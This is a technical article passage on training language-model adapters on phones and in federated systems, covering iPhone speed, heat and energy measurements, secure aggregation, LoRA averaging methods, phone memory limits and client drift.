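| 550 | 1.11 | 3.5 | Finished from a full charge, using 80%; shut down twice from 85%, at 96% and 99% of the steps |
| 500 | 1.16 | 3.6 | – |
| 448 | 1.27 | 4.1 | – |
| 987 | 2.35 | 7.2 | Shut down from a full charge, at 55% of the steps |

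Training time depended on the number of tokens, not the number of reviews. The user with 448 reviews wrote longer ones, so their run took longer than the run with 550 reviews. Attention took less than 1% of each step at these text lengths, so every token took about the same time. A run took 0.0112 seconds per token plus about 13 seconds, and this formula came within 6% of all five measurements.

Training also used a steady 0.04 joules per token, on top of what the phone uses when idle with the screen on. An app could therefore predict the time and energy before starting. A full charge is enough for about 1.3 million tokens, which is why training on the longest history could not finish on battery. The adapter and its optimiser state take only a few megabytes, so the app can save them after every step and keep its progress if the phone shuts down.

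Most people would need far less time. In a second experiment, the model was trained to choose the tag a user would give a film. The median user history had 36 entries, and training took a median of 3 minutes.

### Heat

A cold iPhone processed 166 tokens per second, but every plugged-in run settled at 83 to 89. Half of the slowdown came within about six minutes, and the speed was close to its final level after 32 to 38 minutes. This fits the usual behaviour of a phone at its temperature limit, when the operating system lowers the chip's clock frequency to stop it getting hotter.

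Training speed measured in the first few minutes can be twice the speed of a long run. Song and Tang averaged ten repetitions of a step, which took about three minutes in total for their 3-billion-parameter model, so longer training may be slower than their timings suggest.

The phone cooled quickly once training stopped. After an hour of continuous training, it regained half of the lost speed within four minutes and 95% within six. iOS gives apps only one temperature signal, which has four levels, and that signal took 26 minutes to return to normal. An app that waited for it before resuming would waste about 20 minutes.

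Such a quick recovery suggests that a phone might get more done by pausing regularly. Geyko and colleagues tried three schedules on a hot phone and compared them with continuous training:

| Schedule | Steps per hour, relative to continuous training |
|---|---|
| One-second pause after every step | 91–92% |
| Ten minutes of training, two minutes of rest | 88–89% |
| Three-second pause after every step | 78–79% |

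All three were slower overall. With three-second pauses, the phone ran cooler and a step took 3.6 seconds instead of 5.2, but each pause added 3 seconds to save 1.6. This is probably because a chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher frequency, so its power use rises faster than its speed. The phone can shed heat only at a limited rate, and it does more work within that limit by running slowly all the time than by alternating between running fast and pausing.

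Pauses can still be useful to the phone's owner. Geng and colleagues' Android framework can lower the training frequency by 35% while the battery is below 80%. In their test of the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model on a Huawei nova 9 Pro, the phone ran on battery for 4.2 hours with pauses, instead of 3.0, before falling to 10%. When plugged in, it charged from 10% to full in just under 3 hours instead of 4, because it used less power and stayed cooler. The loss fell at a similar rate over time with and without pauses, but they did not report steps per hour, so the result doesn't contradict the iPhone measurements.

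Complete runs on Android took much longer than on the iPhone, even for smaller models. The framework uses only the phone's main processor. Its runs on an iQOO 15 lasted between 4.5 hours and 20 days. The longest run trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on WikiText-2. Geng and colleagues put its energy use at 1,232 kilojoules, or about 22 full charges of an iPhone 17 Pro.

Even that figure may be too low, because it implies an average of only 0.7 watts, compared with 4 watts for training on the iPhone. Geng and colleagues calculated the figure from Android's built-in power profile instead of measuring battery use. In their test on the Huawei phone, training used 90% of the battery in three hours, which means roughly 3.5 to 6 watts for a typical battery of 3,000 to 5,000 mAh. The difference between the two phones' chips is probably too small to explain a gap that large.

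### Missing software for the backward pass

On the iPhone, the backward pass took most of the time. With checkpointing, it involves about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, but it initially took 3.4 to 4.4 times as long.

The cause was that training in MLX, Apple's framework, used a slow general-purpose routine for the backward pass instead of a faster one that could use the matrix hardware in the iPhone's graphics processor. The faster routine also looked up the weights and their scales in the wrong places and, with some matrix sizes, read and wrote past the end of the matrix.

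Geyko and colleagues fixed both errors and connected the routine. The backward pass then took 1.8 to 2.2 times as long as the forward pass, as expected from the arithmetic. On battery, the repair cut the run with 405 reviews from 2.55 hours to 1.74 and its energy use from 39.3 kilojoules to 26.2. The loss followed almost the same course as before. MLX has included the repair since version 0.32.3, and the speeds in the table above are from the repaired version.

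Other phone software has a similar gap. Geyko and colleagues found that six runtimes have no backward pass for quantised weights, including Apple's Core ML and Google's LiteRT, which many apps use to run models. Besides MLX, only the PyTorch project's ExecuTorch had a fast routine, which was not added until July 2026. Running a model never requires a backward pass, so developers had little reason to write or test one. On many phones, better software alone could probably make adapter training considerably faster.

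The choice of adapter also affects training speed. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 slowed training by only 8 to 10%, but attaching adapters to all seven weight matrices in each block instead of two slowed it by 17 to 27%. Adapting only the last 24 of the 36 blocks made training 34 to 45% faster. In a server test on the film task, this lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 47.6%.

### How good the adapters were

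A server first trained a task adapter on records from many users and merged it into the model's weights. The phone then trained a personal adapter on top of the merged model, using one user's history.

Geyko and colleagues compared phone and server training on the film task, using the same 100 users and 3,302 test questions. Personal adapters trained on a server raised accuracy from 36.1% to 48.8%, and those trained and tested on the phone raised it from 36.6% to 48.6%. The two sets of adapters gave different answers to 7.8% of the questions, but neither was clearly better.

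Most of this gain came from learning about the individual. When Geyko and colleagues trained each adapter on another user's history, accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. But the gain was very uneven. Eight users with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. Heavy users contributed more to the 12-point gain over all questions, so the average gain per user was only 2.7 points on the phone.

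Film tagging was also the most favourable of seven tasks. The server-trained personal adapters helped on five of them, mostly by small margins. Accuracy at sorting news articles rose from 80.5% to 81.1%, while the adapters made the model slightly worse at paraphrasing tweets and writing titles for papers. For star ratings, the task in the long iPhone runs, the average error fell from 0.223 to 0.205 stars in a server test with about one prediction per user. The evidence that phone training matches server training therefore comes from one task, with mostly short histories.

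The shared task adapter helped much more consistently. In a separate test with users whose records were not in its training data, the model tagged 27.8% of films correctly when its prompt included four of the user's earlier records. Adding the task adapter raised this to 54.7% and improved results on all seven tasks. Some of the improvement must come from learning what kind of answer each task requires. The shared adapter is the part that needs many people's data, so a federated system would have to train it. Here, a server trained it on a benchmark's pooled records.

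### Training while nobody uses the phone

Federated systems in production avoid most of the battery problem by waiting until phones are charging. Google's keyboard training in 2018 also required phones to be idle and on an unmetered network. The iPhone tests could not work this way because the app had to stay open to keep its access to the graphics processor.

According to Apple's documentation for *BGProcessingTask*, an iOS app can run a background job for minutes while the phone is idle, but iOS ends the job when the owner starts using the phone. The app can ask iOS to wait until the phone is on a charger and connected to a network. In *Finish tasks in the background*, a 2025 talk for developers, an Apple engineer recommends this kind of job for work that isn't urgent and mentions running a machine-learning model as a possible use. The engineer also warns that iOS never guarantees background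 time, so apps should save their progress often.

These conditions are close to those Google chose for its federated training. A few minutes could also be enough for one federated round, though not for training a personal adapter that takes hours. The main obstacle on an iPhone is the lack of access to the graphics processor.

iOS 26 added a second kind of background job, which can use the graphics processor on supported devices. The iPhone 17 Pro that Geyko and colleagues tested was not supported. In a 2025 thread on Apple's developer forum, *BGTaskScheduler.supportedResources incorrectly reports no GPU support*, a developer repeats an Apple engineer's answer that only iPads with an M3 chip or better qualified at the time.

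Apple's *BGContinuedProcessingTask* would be unsuitable for federated learning even if more devices supported it. The user has to start each job with a tap or similar action, whereas federated training on millions of phones has to start without anyone's involvement. Apple also tells developers not to use these jobs for automatic work such as backups. According to Apple's documentation, iOS displays the job's progress, lets the user cancel it, and may end it abruptly if resources run short.

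These rules apply to ordinary apps. Apple has its own system for federated training on iPhones and could presumably give that system more access than it gives other developers' apps.

Android is less restrictive. It lets an app keep a long task running behind other apps and can forecast how close the phone is to slowing down from heat. Geng and colleagues tested a health assistant that trained on students' phones at night. In daily use, it needs to learn only from the few questions and answers generated from that day's records. This is good evidence that regular night-time training is practical for a half-billion-parameter model on the main processor, but none of these tests covers a 3-billion-parameter model training in the background on either system.

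An iPhone owner could leave the training app open overnight while the phone charges. The plugged-in runs used this setup and were only 5 to 10% slower than training on battery. Leaving the app open overnight may be acceptable to someone who wants a personal model, but a federated system would need thousands of people to do it regularly.

### Two estimates of the total work

The two calculations below use the iPhone measurements to estimate what federated training would require of phones like this one. Nobody has run either experiment.

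In the first, a cohort trains an adapter for a 3-billion-parameter model, and each phone processes 20,000 tokens in a round. That is roughly 15,000 words. In the 2018 keyboard training, each client contributed about 400 sentences, or perhaps 4,000 words. At the sustained speed, the iPhone would need

$$20{,}000 \times 0.0112\ \text{s} = 224\ \text{s}, \qquad 20{,}000 \times 0.04\ \text{J} = 800\ \text{J}$$

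The phone's battery holds 55,600 joules, so one round would use 1.4% of a charge. The round would finish just within the four minutes that Meta allowed its clients. This estimate is somewhat high, because a phone that starts cold would finish before it had slowed down fully. At the starting speed of 166 tokens per second, the round would take two minutes.

The estimate leaves out the time to download updates and load the model, and it assumes access to the graphics processor and about 4 GB of memory. With Song and Tang's block-by-block method, which needs far less memory, 20,000 tokens would take 23 minutes on an iPhone 15 Pro Max. For adapters, the battery is therefore a minor obstacle to joining a round, at least on a recent expensive phone. The harder problem is getting access to enough memory and a fast processor while the phone is idle.

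The second estimate is for pre-training all 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. This is 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. Full training adds a fourth large multiplication per layer to the three that an adapter needs with checkpointing, so the time per token rises by a third:

$$60 \times 10^9 \times 0.0112\ \text{s} \times \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 9 \times 10^8\ \text{s} \approx 250{,}000\ \text{phone-hours}$$

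Ten thousand phones could complete the training run in 25 hours each. Each phone would use about 320 kilojoules, or roughly six full battery charges, which is manageable over a few weeks of nightly charging.

This estimate assumes that every phone is as fast as an iPhone 17 Pro, but many are much slower. In a test by Geng and colleagues, the same training update took 15 seconds on the iQOO 15 and 55 seconds on the older nova 9 Pro. The estimate also assumes that full training could match the speed of 4-bit weights, and that federated averaging would learn as much from each token as centralised training.

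Ten thousand people would not have enough text, either. Each phone would need 6 million tokens, but the longest history in the iPhone tests came to less than 0.8 million per pass, even counting the earlier reviews repeated as context. Spreading the work over a million phones would reduce each phone's share to 60,000 tokens, which would take 15 minutes. However, developers now train many small models on trillions of tokens, and training on 6 trillion would bring the time back to 25 hours on each of the million phones.

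Memory is a barrier to pre-training on phones before the total arithmetic is. Training every parameter takes about eight times the memory the iPhone allows an app, so the phone could not complete a single step. It would also have to exchange updates for all 3 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take 6 GB in each direction, compared with a few megabytes for an adapter.

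## Running a round across many phones: traffic, averaging and who can take part

At 16 bits per parameter, a full update to a 3-billion-parameter model is 6 GB, and an update to the 15-million-parameter adapter that Song and Tang trained is 30 MB. At 1 MB per second, the fastest upload that McMahan and colleagues expected from phones, the full update would take 100 minutes and the adapter 30 seconds. Over 3,000 rounds, as in the 2018 keyboard training, the uploads alone would take seven months for full training and about a day for the adapter.

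Google has already trained keyboard models with 6.4 million parameters, whose updates take 26 MB at 32 bits per parameter, close to the size of this adapter. Traffic is therefore a serious obstacle to full training on phones but not to training adapters. Seed-based methods like FedKSeed could cut the upload to kilobytes, but over Wi-Fi that would save only seconds per round.

### Getting the base model onto the phone

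To train an adapter, the phone also needs the frozen base model. At 4 bits, 3 billion parameters take about 1.7 GB, almost 60 times as much as the adapter. *FLoRA* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared traffic over three rounds of adapter training and found that most of it came from the initial download of the base model.

Each phone takes part so rarely that the download is hard to justify. In the 2018 keyboard training, which spread 1.5 million clients over 3,000 rounds, a typical phone took part about once. At that rate, a phone would download 1.7 GB to contribute a single 30 MB update.

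Some phones already have a suitable model because it comes with the operating system. Android Authority, a technology news site, lists the two versions of Google's Gemini Nano 4 at 4.2 GB and 5.9 GB and recommends a phone with at least 12 GB of memory. If a training program could use this copy, only the adapter would have to cross the network. But the program would need access to the model's weights, and a service built to run the model may return only its output.

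All phones in a cohort would also need the same version of the model. An adapter is a correction to one set of weights, so averaging corrections to two different models gives a result that fits neither. If the models differ in size, the adapter matrices don't have the same dimensions and can't be averaged at all. With several versions in use, the server would have to train a separate adapter for each, with less data for each one. A system update could also replace the base model halfway through training.

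Phones differ widely in their software. In the second quarter of 2026, 64% of Android users of the AnTuTu benchmark app outside mainland China had Android 16, 17% had Android 15, and most of the rest had older versions (houxiangyu, 2026, *Q2 2026 Android User Preference Report*). Daly and colleagues (2024) list differences in software version among the problems that make training across phones "often possible but seldom easy".

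### Adding up updates without reading them

A server that sees one phone's update may be able to work out some of the text behind it. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding each update under random numbers that cancel out in the total:

1. Each pair of clients uses a cryptographic key exchange to agree on a secret seed.
2. Both clients expand the seed into the same mask, a list of random numbers as long as the update. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.
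3. The server adds up the masked updates. Each mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the sum of the real updates remains.

If $u_i$ is the update from client $i$ and $m_{ij}$ is the mask it shares with client $j$, the client sends

$$y_i = u_i + \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} m_{ij} \pmod R$$

If a phone drops out, its partners' masks no longer cancel. Phones therefore exchange pieces of their mask seeds in advance, so the server can rebuild the missing masks if enough phones remain. Each phone also adds a second mask of its own, which stops the server from declaring a phone missing and then reading its late update.

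Masking adds overhead in proportion to the length of the update. The masks work only on whole numbers that wrap around at $R$, and $R$ has to be large enough for the total. The sum of 1,000 16-bit numbers can need up to 26 bits, so each masked number takes 26 bits and the adapter's upload grows from 30 to 49 MB.

Generating the masks takes computation too. If each of 1,000 phones shares a mask with every other phone, each must generate 15 billion random numbers for the adapter, or 3 trillion for a full update. Newer protocols reduce this by pairing each phone with only some of the others. With 100 partners, those counts fall to 1.5 billion and 300 billion.

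According to Daly and colleagues, an efficient protocol can handle models with millions of parameters and thousands of clients per round, and Google has used it for keyboard models. The adapter is about five times as long as the largest keyboard model Zhang and colleagues list, which is probably manageable, but a full update would be a thousand times as long.

### Slow phones

Phones finish their local training at very different times. The earlier estimates for a contribution of 20,000 tokens were about 4 minutes on an iPhone 17 Pro and 23 minutes on an iPhone 15 Pro Max with Apple's low-memory method.

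Google's synchronous rounds deal with this by oversampling. The server might invite 1,300 phones, close the round when 1,000 have reported, and discard the other phones' work. This keeps rounds short, but the discarded work comes mostly from slow phones.

In Meta's asynchronous design, the server accepts updates as they arrive, so a slow phone can still contribute even though it trained an old version of the model. If the server made a new version every 4 minutes, the slower iPhone's update would be five versions out of date. Servers often give outdated updates less weight, which reduces the influence of slow phones, though less than discarding their work would.

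Asynchronous training is also hard to combine with the masking protocol, because clients have to know their partners before they upload. Sealed server hardware can add up the updates without masks.

### Why averaging adapters can go wrong

Federated averaging takes the mean of each parameter across phones. An adapter's parameters are the entries of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, but the model uses only their product. Multiplying the averaged matrices generally gives a different result from averaging each phone's product.

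Suppose each matrix is a single number. One client ends the round with $A = 1$ and $B = 1$, and the other with $A = -1$ and $B = -1$. Both products are 1, so the clients have learned the same change. But the means of $A$ and $B$ are both 0, so the server's product is 0 and the change is lost.

For $K$ clients with equal weight, the error is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k A_k B_k - \bar A \bar B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (A_k - \bar A)(B_k - \bar B)$$

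where $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the means. Clients normally start each round from the same adapter, so after a few steps both differences are small and their product is smaller still. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, explain that the error can grow when clients take many steps between averages or hold very different data.

Wang and colleagues go further and write that, with enough clients, the error exceeds the real update. This does not follow from the formula when clients share a starting point, because the formula averages over clients instead of adding them up. It could happen if every client drew its own random starting values for $A$, since the mean of many independent random matrices is close to zero. In their description of the standard method, clients do initialise their own adapters, and some of their tests ran for only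 one round, so their setup may have made plain averaging look worse than it has to be.

### Freezing one of the two matrices

LoRA normally starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$. In Sun and colleagues' FFA-LoRA, all clients keep the same random $A$ fixed and train only $B$, so the mean of their products $AB$ equals $A\bar B$ exactly. Each client also uploads about half as much.

The test used RoBERTa-large and three clients that took ten local steps per round for 1,000 rounds. The task, MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the most uneven split, 90% of each client's examples had the same answer.

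| Data on the three clients | Ordinary LoRA (%) | Frozen $A$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of answers | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| Moderately different | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Very different | 82.0 | 85.1 |

Freezing $A$ clearly improved accuracy only when the data was very uneven. In that case, ordinary LoRA's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.7 points over 20 runs, compared with 1.1 with $A$ frozen, so a few failed runs may account for most of the difference in accuracy.

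However, freezing $A$ limits what the adapter can learn. At rank 8, an adapter on a layer with 2,048 inputs can respond to only eight fixed, random directions in that input. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) proves that training cannot reach the best solution if it lies outside the set these directions allow. Its method trains $A$ and $B$ alternately within each client's local steps.

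Other comparisons favour ordinary LoRA. In *Decentralized Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), ten clients with different data trained without a central server, and ordinary LoRA scored two to three points higher on average than the version with $A$ frozen. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) also found no improvement from freezing $A$, with or without privacy noise, in tests that included Reddit posts. Averaging error therefore seems to be a modest problem unless clients' data differ greatly. Phones hold very different text, but each takes part briefly in a large cohort, and tests with three or ten clients provide little evidence about that case.

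### Stacking adapters and mixing their sizes

Wang and colleagues keep both matrices trainable and avoid averaging them. Their server places the clients' $A$ matrices side by side and their $B$ matrices on top of one another:

$$\sum_k p_k A_k B_k = \begin{bmatrix} p_1A_1 & \cdots & p_KA_K \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} B_1 \\ \vdots \\ B_K \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $p_k$ is the client's share of the data. The result is exact. Each phone adds the product to its base model and starts a fresh adapter in the next round.

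Stacking was tested on models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, using ten clients and one to three rounds. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter Llama scored 4.21 for chat quality with stacking, 3.07 with plain averaging and 4.38 with centralised training. On MMLU, stacking scored higher in every comparison between adapters of equal rank, but mostly by less than two points. The sampling error of a single score is about 1.2 points, because only 1,444 questions were used. The centralised model was a weak baseline on MMLU, where it did worse than the stacked one in five of six comparisons.

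Stacking doesn't scale to a phone cohort. *CFLoRA* (2026) points out that the rank of the adapter the server sends back is the sum of all the clients' ranks. With 1,000 phones and 30 MB adapters, every phone would download 30 GB, five times the size of the base model at 16 bits. The server also needs access to each client's separate matrices, which secure aggregation prevents. Wang and colleagues suggest splitting and shuffling the adapters, but that hides them only from other clients.

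If a phone stores its base model at 4 bits, rounding would also erase much of the change the phone is supposed to add. Even without rounding, restarting the adapter introduces new random values in each round, which *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026) counts as a substantial source of noise.

*A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) combines the two ideas by having clients first train both matrices with stacking, then freeze the learned $A$ and exchange only $B$. This avoids fixing $A$ at random values, though phones would probably have to use plain averaging in the first phase. *FedLoVA* (2026) describes FedSA-LoRA, in which clients share only $A$ and keep their own $B$. This suits personalisation better than it suits training one model for everyone, because a new user would have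 no trained $B$.

Other methods give weak devices adapters of lower rank. HetLoRA, as *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) describes it, pads the smaller matrices with zeros before averaging, then cuts the result down to each client's rank. The averaging error remains, and the padding can dilute what the larger adapters have learned. If only one client in ten uses the highest ranks, a simple average divides the entries for those ranks by ten in both matrices. Their product shrinks to a hundredth of its original size, while a correct average would leave a tenth.

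Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of padding with ranks from 4 to 64. After training on the Alpaca instructions, Llama scored 8.0% on MMLU with padding and 29.5% with stacking. Guessing would give 25%, so the padded model had probably stopped answering in the required form. Mixed ranks could hurt stacking too, as in one test where the smaller model's score fell from 30.8% to 18.5%. *FedHL* (2025) argues that exact averaging is not enough with mixed ranks, because cutting adapters down introduces a separate problem.

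A lower adapter rank would hardly help a weak phone take part. Halving the 15-million-parameter adapter saves about 120 MB of memory with Adam, but the phone still has to hold the frozen weights and the activations.

### Which phones have enough memory

*CooperLLM* estimates how many devices could fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Of the 200 clients it emulates, 30% have 4 GB of memory, 25% have 8 GB, 20% have 16 GB, 15% have 32 GB and 10% have 64 GB.

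| Tokens per text | Full fine-tuning (% of clients) | LoRA (% of clients) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 8,000 or more | 0 | 0 |

These memory sizes come from Nvidia's Jetson boards, not phones. At 1,000 tokens, LoRA needed 24.6 GB, so only the clients with 32 or 64 GB could take part. Typical phones, with 4 to 16 GB, could not have taken part at any length. But the estimate overstates how much memory phone software needs, because it assumes 16-bit weights and much higher activation memory than the phone methods use.

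The AnTuTu data show roughly how much memory Android phones in use have. The table compares this with Android 17's standard limits for two ways of training an adapter for a 3-billion-parameter model. Ordinary checkpointing needs 4.1 GB for 1,024 tokens, and Apple's block-by-block method needs 0.66 GB for 256 tokens.

| Installed memory | Share of AnTuTu users (%) | 4.1 GB, app on screen | 4.1 GB, app off screen | 0.66 GB, app off screen |
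|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 7.6 | No | No | Yes |
| 6 GB | 9.5 | Borderline | No | Yes |
| 8 GB | 40.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 12 GB | 35.8 | Yes | Borderline | Yes |
| 16 GB | 6.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only 6% of these phones clearly qualify with ordinary checkpointing in the background, but nearly all of them do with Apple's method. This assumes that the iPhone measurements carry over to Android and that the phone has that much memory free, which is doubtful at 4 GB. Many cheaper phones would also be too slow to finish before a synchronous round closed.

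AnTuTu's users probably have better phones than most people. Their phones average about 9.4 GB of RAM, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025* (2026) gives an average of 8.4 GB for all smartphones sold worldwide in December 2025. Phones in use are on average older than phones on sale, so they probably average even less. Phones costing $600 or more averaged around 11 GB, but Android Authority's *Some of the best-selling Android phones in 2026 skip a feature* (2026) reports that the best-selling Android phone in early 2026 was a budget model, the Galaxy A07 4G.

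### The memory shortage

Memory in new phones will probably increase only slowly before 2028, because AI data centres have made it scarce and expensive. Memory now makes up as much as 64% of the cost of a cheap phone, according to *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* (Killian, 2026). Counterpoint Research reports that most flagship phones are keeping their 2025 memory sizes and that some entry-level models are going back to less.

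Phone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 20% lower than a year earlier, and only Apple and Samsung gained market share, according to Counterpoint estimates reported in *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026). The research firm Omdia expected shipments of phones under $400 to fall by more than 22% over the year, according to TechNews' *AI 吞噬全球記憶體產能，低階平價手機市場陷史上最大萎縮* (2026).

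The market researcher IDC expects the decline to continue, as Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports:

| Phones shipped (millions) | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 533 | 180 |
| $200 or more | about 740 | about 770 |
| All | about 1,270 | 953 |

The average memory of new phones may still rise, because cheap phones are disappearing. But the number of phones sold for $200 or more hardly changes, and some of those will be budget phones that have gone up in price. People who would have bought a cheap phone may keep their old one instead. IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028. The research firm TrendForce expects memory contract prices to start falling in early 2028, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026).

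Better software could therefore do more for participation over the next two years than new phones will.

### When only expensive phones contribute

Unequal participation changes what the model learns. If $q_k$ is the chance that client $k$ takes part, $n_k$ its number of examples and $f_k(w)$ the model's average error on them, training tends to minimise

$$\sum_k q_k\, n_k\, f_k(w)$$

instead of the same sum without $q_k$. The model will therefore fit the text of people with capable phones better than everyone else's.

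Suppose 10% of an app's users write in a certain language. If 5% of them have a phone that can train the model, compared with 40% of all other users, speakers of that language would make up 1.4% of the participants. Their slang, place names and spelling would have very little influence on the shared adapter.

The server could give each of these participants eight times the weight, but then a few people would represent the whole group and could strongly influence the result. Privacy protections that limit each person's influence would also counteract the extra weight. Weighting can't help people whose phones never take part.

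In the FedHybrid simulation, excluding phones with too little memory lowered accuracy by 14%, though part of that loss may have come from training on less data.

The bias matters less if the finished model runs only on phones that could have trained it, since the people left out of training would not use it either. But many phones can run a model they cannot train. Those phones can at least test it on their own text, because testing needs only forward passes. The server could then compare the model's accuracy on phones that trained it with its accuracy on phones that could not.

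## How close federated training comes to centralised training

Federated training has three alternatives, and comparing it with each answers a different question:

- A server could gather everyone's data and train on it. The difference in quality is the cost of leaving the data where it is.
- A developer could train on public data alone. The difference shows what the users' data is worth.
- Each client could train alone. The difference shows what clients gain by cooperating.

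A federated model can be the best model anyone can train even if it does worse than a centralised one would, because the developer often cannot collect the data that centralised training needs. In the 2018 keyboard test, the federated model did slightly better than the centralised one on text from the phones, perhaps because it was trained on better data.

Many studies report only one or two of these comparisons. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compares 8-billion-parameter models that were not fine-tuned with ones fine-tuned at a single site, through federated training, and through centralised training. A model without fine-tuning is a rather weak stand-in for one trained on public data, because fine-tuning also teaches the model the form of the answer. A fairer test would fine-tune it on public examples of the same task.

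### Why clients drift apart

When clients take more than one training step between averages, each client's model moves towards the best model for its own data. This is called client drift, and it is harmful because the average of the clients' best models is usually not the best model for their combined data.

Take a model with one parameter, $x$, and two clients with the losses

$$f_1(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2, \qquad f_2(x) = \tfrac{9}{2}(x-1)^2$$

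The first client's loss is lowest at 0 and the second's at 1. Their combined loss is lowest where the slopes cancel, $x + 9(x-1) = 0$, which gives 0.9. This is close to 1 because the second client's loss rises nine times as steeply. But if each client trains to its own optimum, the server averages 0 and 1 and gets 0.5, where the combined loss is 1.25, compared with 0.45 at the joint optimum. More rounds don't help, because the clients return to 0 and 1 every time.

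With $K$ local steps at learning rate $\eta$, the rounds settle at

$$x^* = \frac{1-b}{(1-a)+(1-b)}, \qquad a = (1-\eta)^K, \quad b = (1-9\eta)^K$$

For a learning rate of 0.01, this gives:

| Local steps per round | Final $x$ | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

Ten local steps barely raise the loss in this example, but a hundred nearly double it. If both clients had the same optimum, any number of local steps would be harmless. Experiments in which all clients hold similar data can therefore make long local training look safer than it would be on phones.

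### Ways to reduce the gap

The simplest remedy is to take fewer or smaller local steps. In the example, training with ten local steps at a learning rate of 0.001 settles at 0.897. This takes more rounds, and so more traffic and waiting.

Language models show the same trade-off. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), eight workers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity rose from 18.7 when they averaged every 100 steps to 22.7 at 500 steps and 28.2 at 1,000. But on a 100-megabit-per-second connection, the workers were busy 36% of the time when averaging every 100 steps and 85% of the time at 1,000. All the workers used the same public corpus, so differences in their data are probably not the main cause of the higher perplexity. Because the amount of text was fixed, averaging less often also meant fewer averages in total.

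Synchronising less often had a much smaller effect in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025). Two workers reached a perplexity of 34.1 when they synchronised at every step, 35.4 at every 128 steps and 36.4 at every 512. With four workers, synchronising every 128 steps worked slightly better than synchronising at every step.

The server can also do more than average. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each worker trains with AdamW for $H$ steps, and the server treats the average change as if it were a gradient:

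$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta^{\text{old}} - \theta_m\right), \qquad \theta^{\text{new}} = \text{OuterOpt}(\theta^{\text{old}}, \Delta)$$

Here $M$ is the number of workers, $\theta_m$ is worker $m$'s model after local training, and OuterOpt is the server's own optimiser. When OuterOpt is gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, the update is plain averaging. DiLoCo instead uses momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the next one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this produces a much better model than plain averaging.

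Momentum doesn't remove the bias in the two-client example, because with or without it the server model settles only at the point where the average change is zero. Momentum can get the model there in fewer rounds, which makes shorter local training more practical.

Starting from a model that already works fairly well also helps, because the clients' copies need to change less and so have less room to drift apart. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (Sani, Iacob et al., 2024) cites two earlier studies in which central pre-training on public text improved later federated fine-tuning. In one, 1% of a large public corpus was enough, and in the other, the benefit held even when clients' data differed. Adapter training on phones would always have this advantage, since it starts from an already trained model.

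### Pre-training across data centres and the internet

Sending a full gradient at every step is far too slow over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take 5,000 years. Every large run outside a single data centre therefore averages the participants' updates infrequently, compresses them, or does both.

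Sani and colleagues trained the FlowerLLM models, which have 75 million to 1.3 billion parameters, from scratch. They split a public web corpus at random among eight clients, each of which trained for 500 local steps per round. Centralised training reached slightly better perplexity than federated training at the small sizes, but the two were nearly identical at 1.3 billion parameters. The clients' models also became similar sooner at that size, after 4 rounds compared with more than 20 for the smallest model.

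The training settings complicate both findings. The largest model used a server learning rate of 0.7 and the others used 0.1, so size may not be the only reason for the faster agreement. The centralised model had the same batch size as a single client, so if the comparison was at equal numbers of steps, the eight clients together had processed eight times as much text as it had.

Google's newer experiments are a stronger test. Douillard and colleagues trained models with eight decoupled learners, each a separate group of TPU chips, and compared them with ordinary synchronised training. At 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, the two methods produced about the same average benchmark results. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 69.8 on text with decoupled learners and 70.1 with synchronised training. On images, it scored 58.8 and 58.7, respectively.

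In a simulation with hardware failures at a rate that would interrupt a cluster of 1.2 million chips more than once a minute, the eight learners still did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for synchronised training. The text score stayed at 69.8.

Their test with chips of unequal speed is more relevant to phones. When the server updated a 2-billion-parameter model as soon as any one learner was ready, the model scored 51.4 on text and 25.7 on images. Waiting for all eight learners gave 54.4 and 37.6 but left chips idle 16% of the time. A short grace period, which let most learners report without holding up the rest, gave 55.3 and 37.0 with no idle time. A server that accepts late updates can therefore produce a worse model if it merges too few of them at once.

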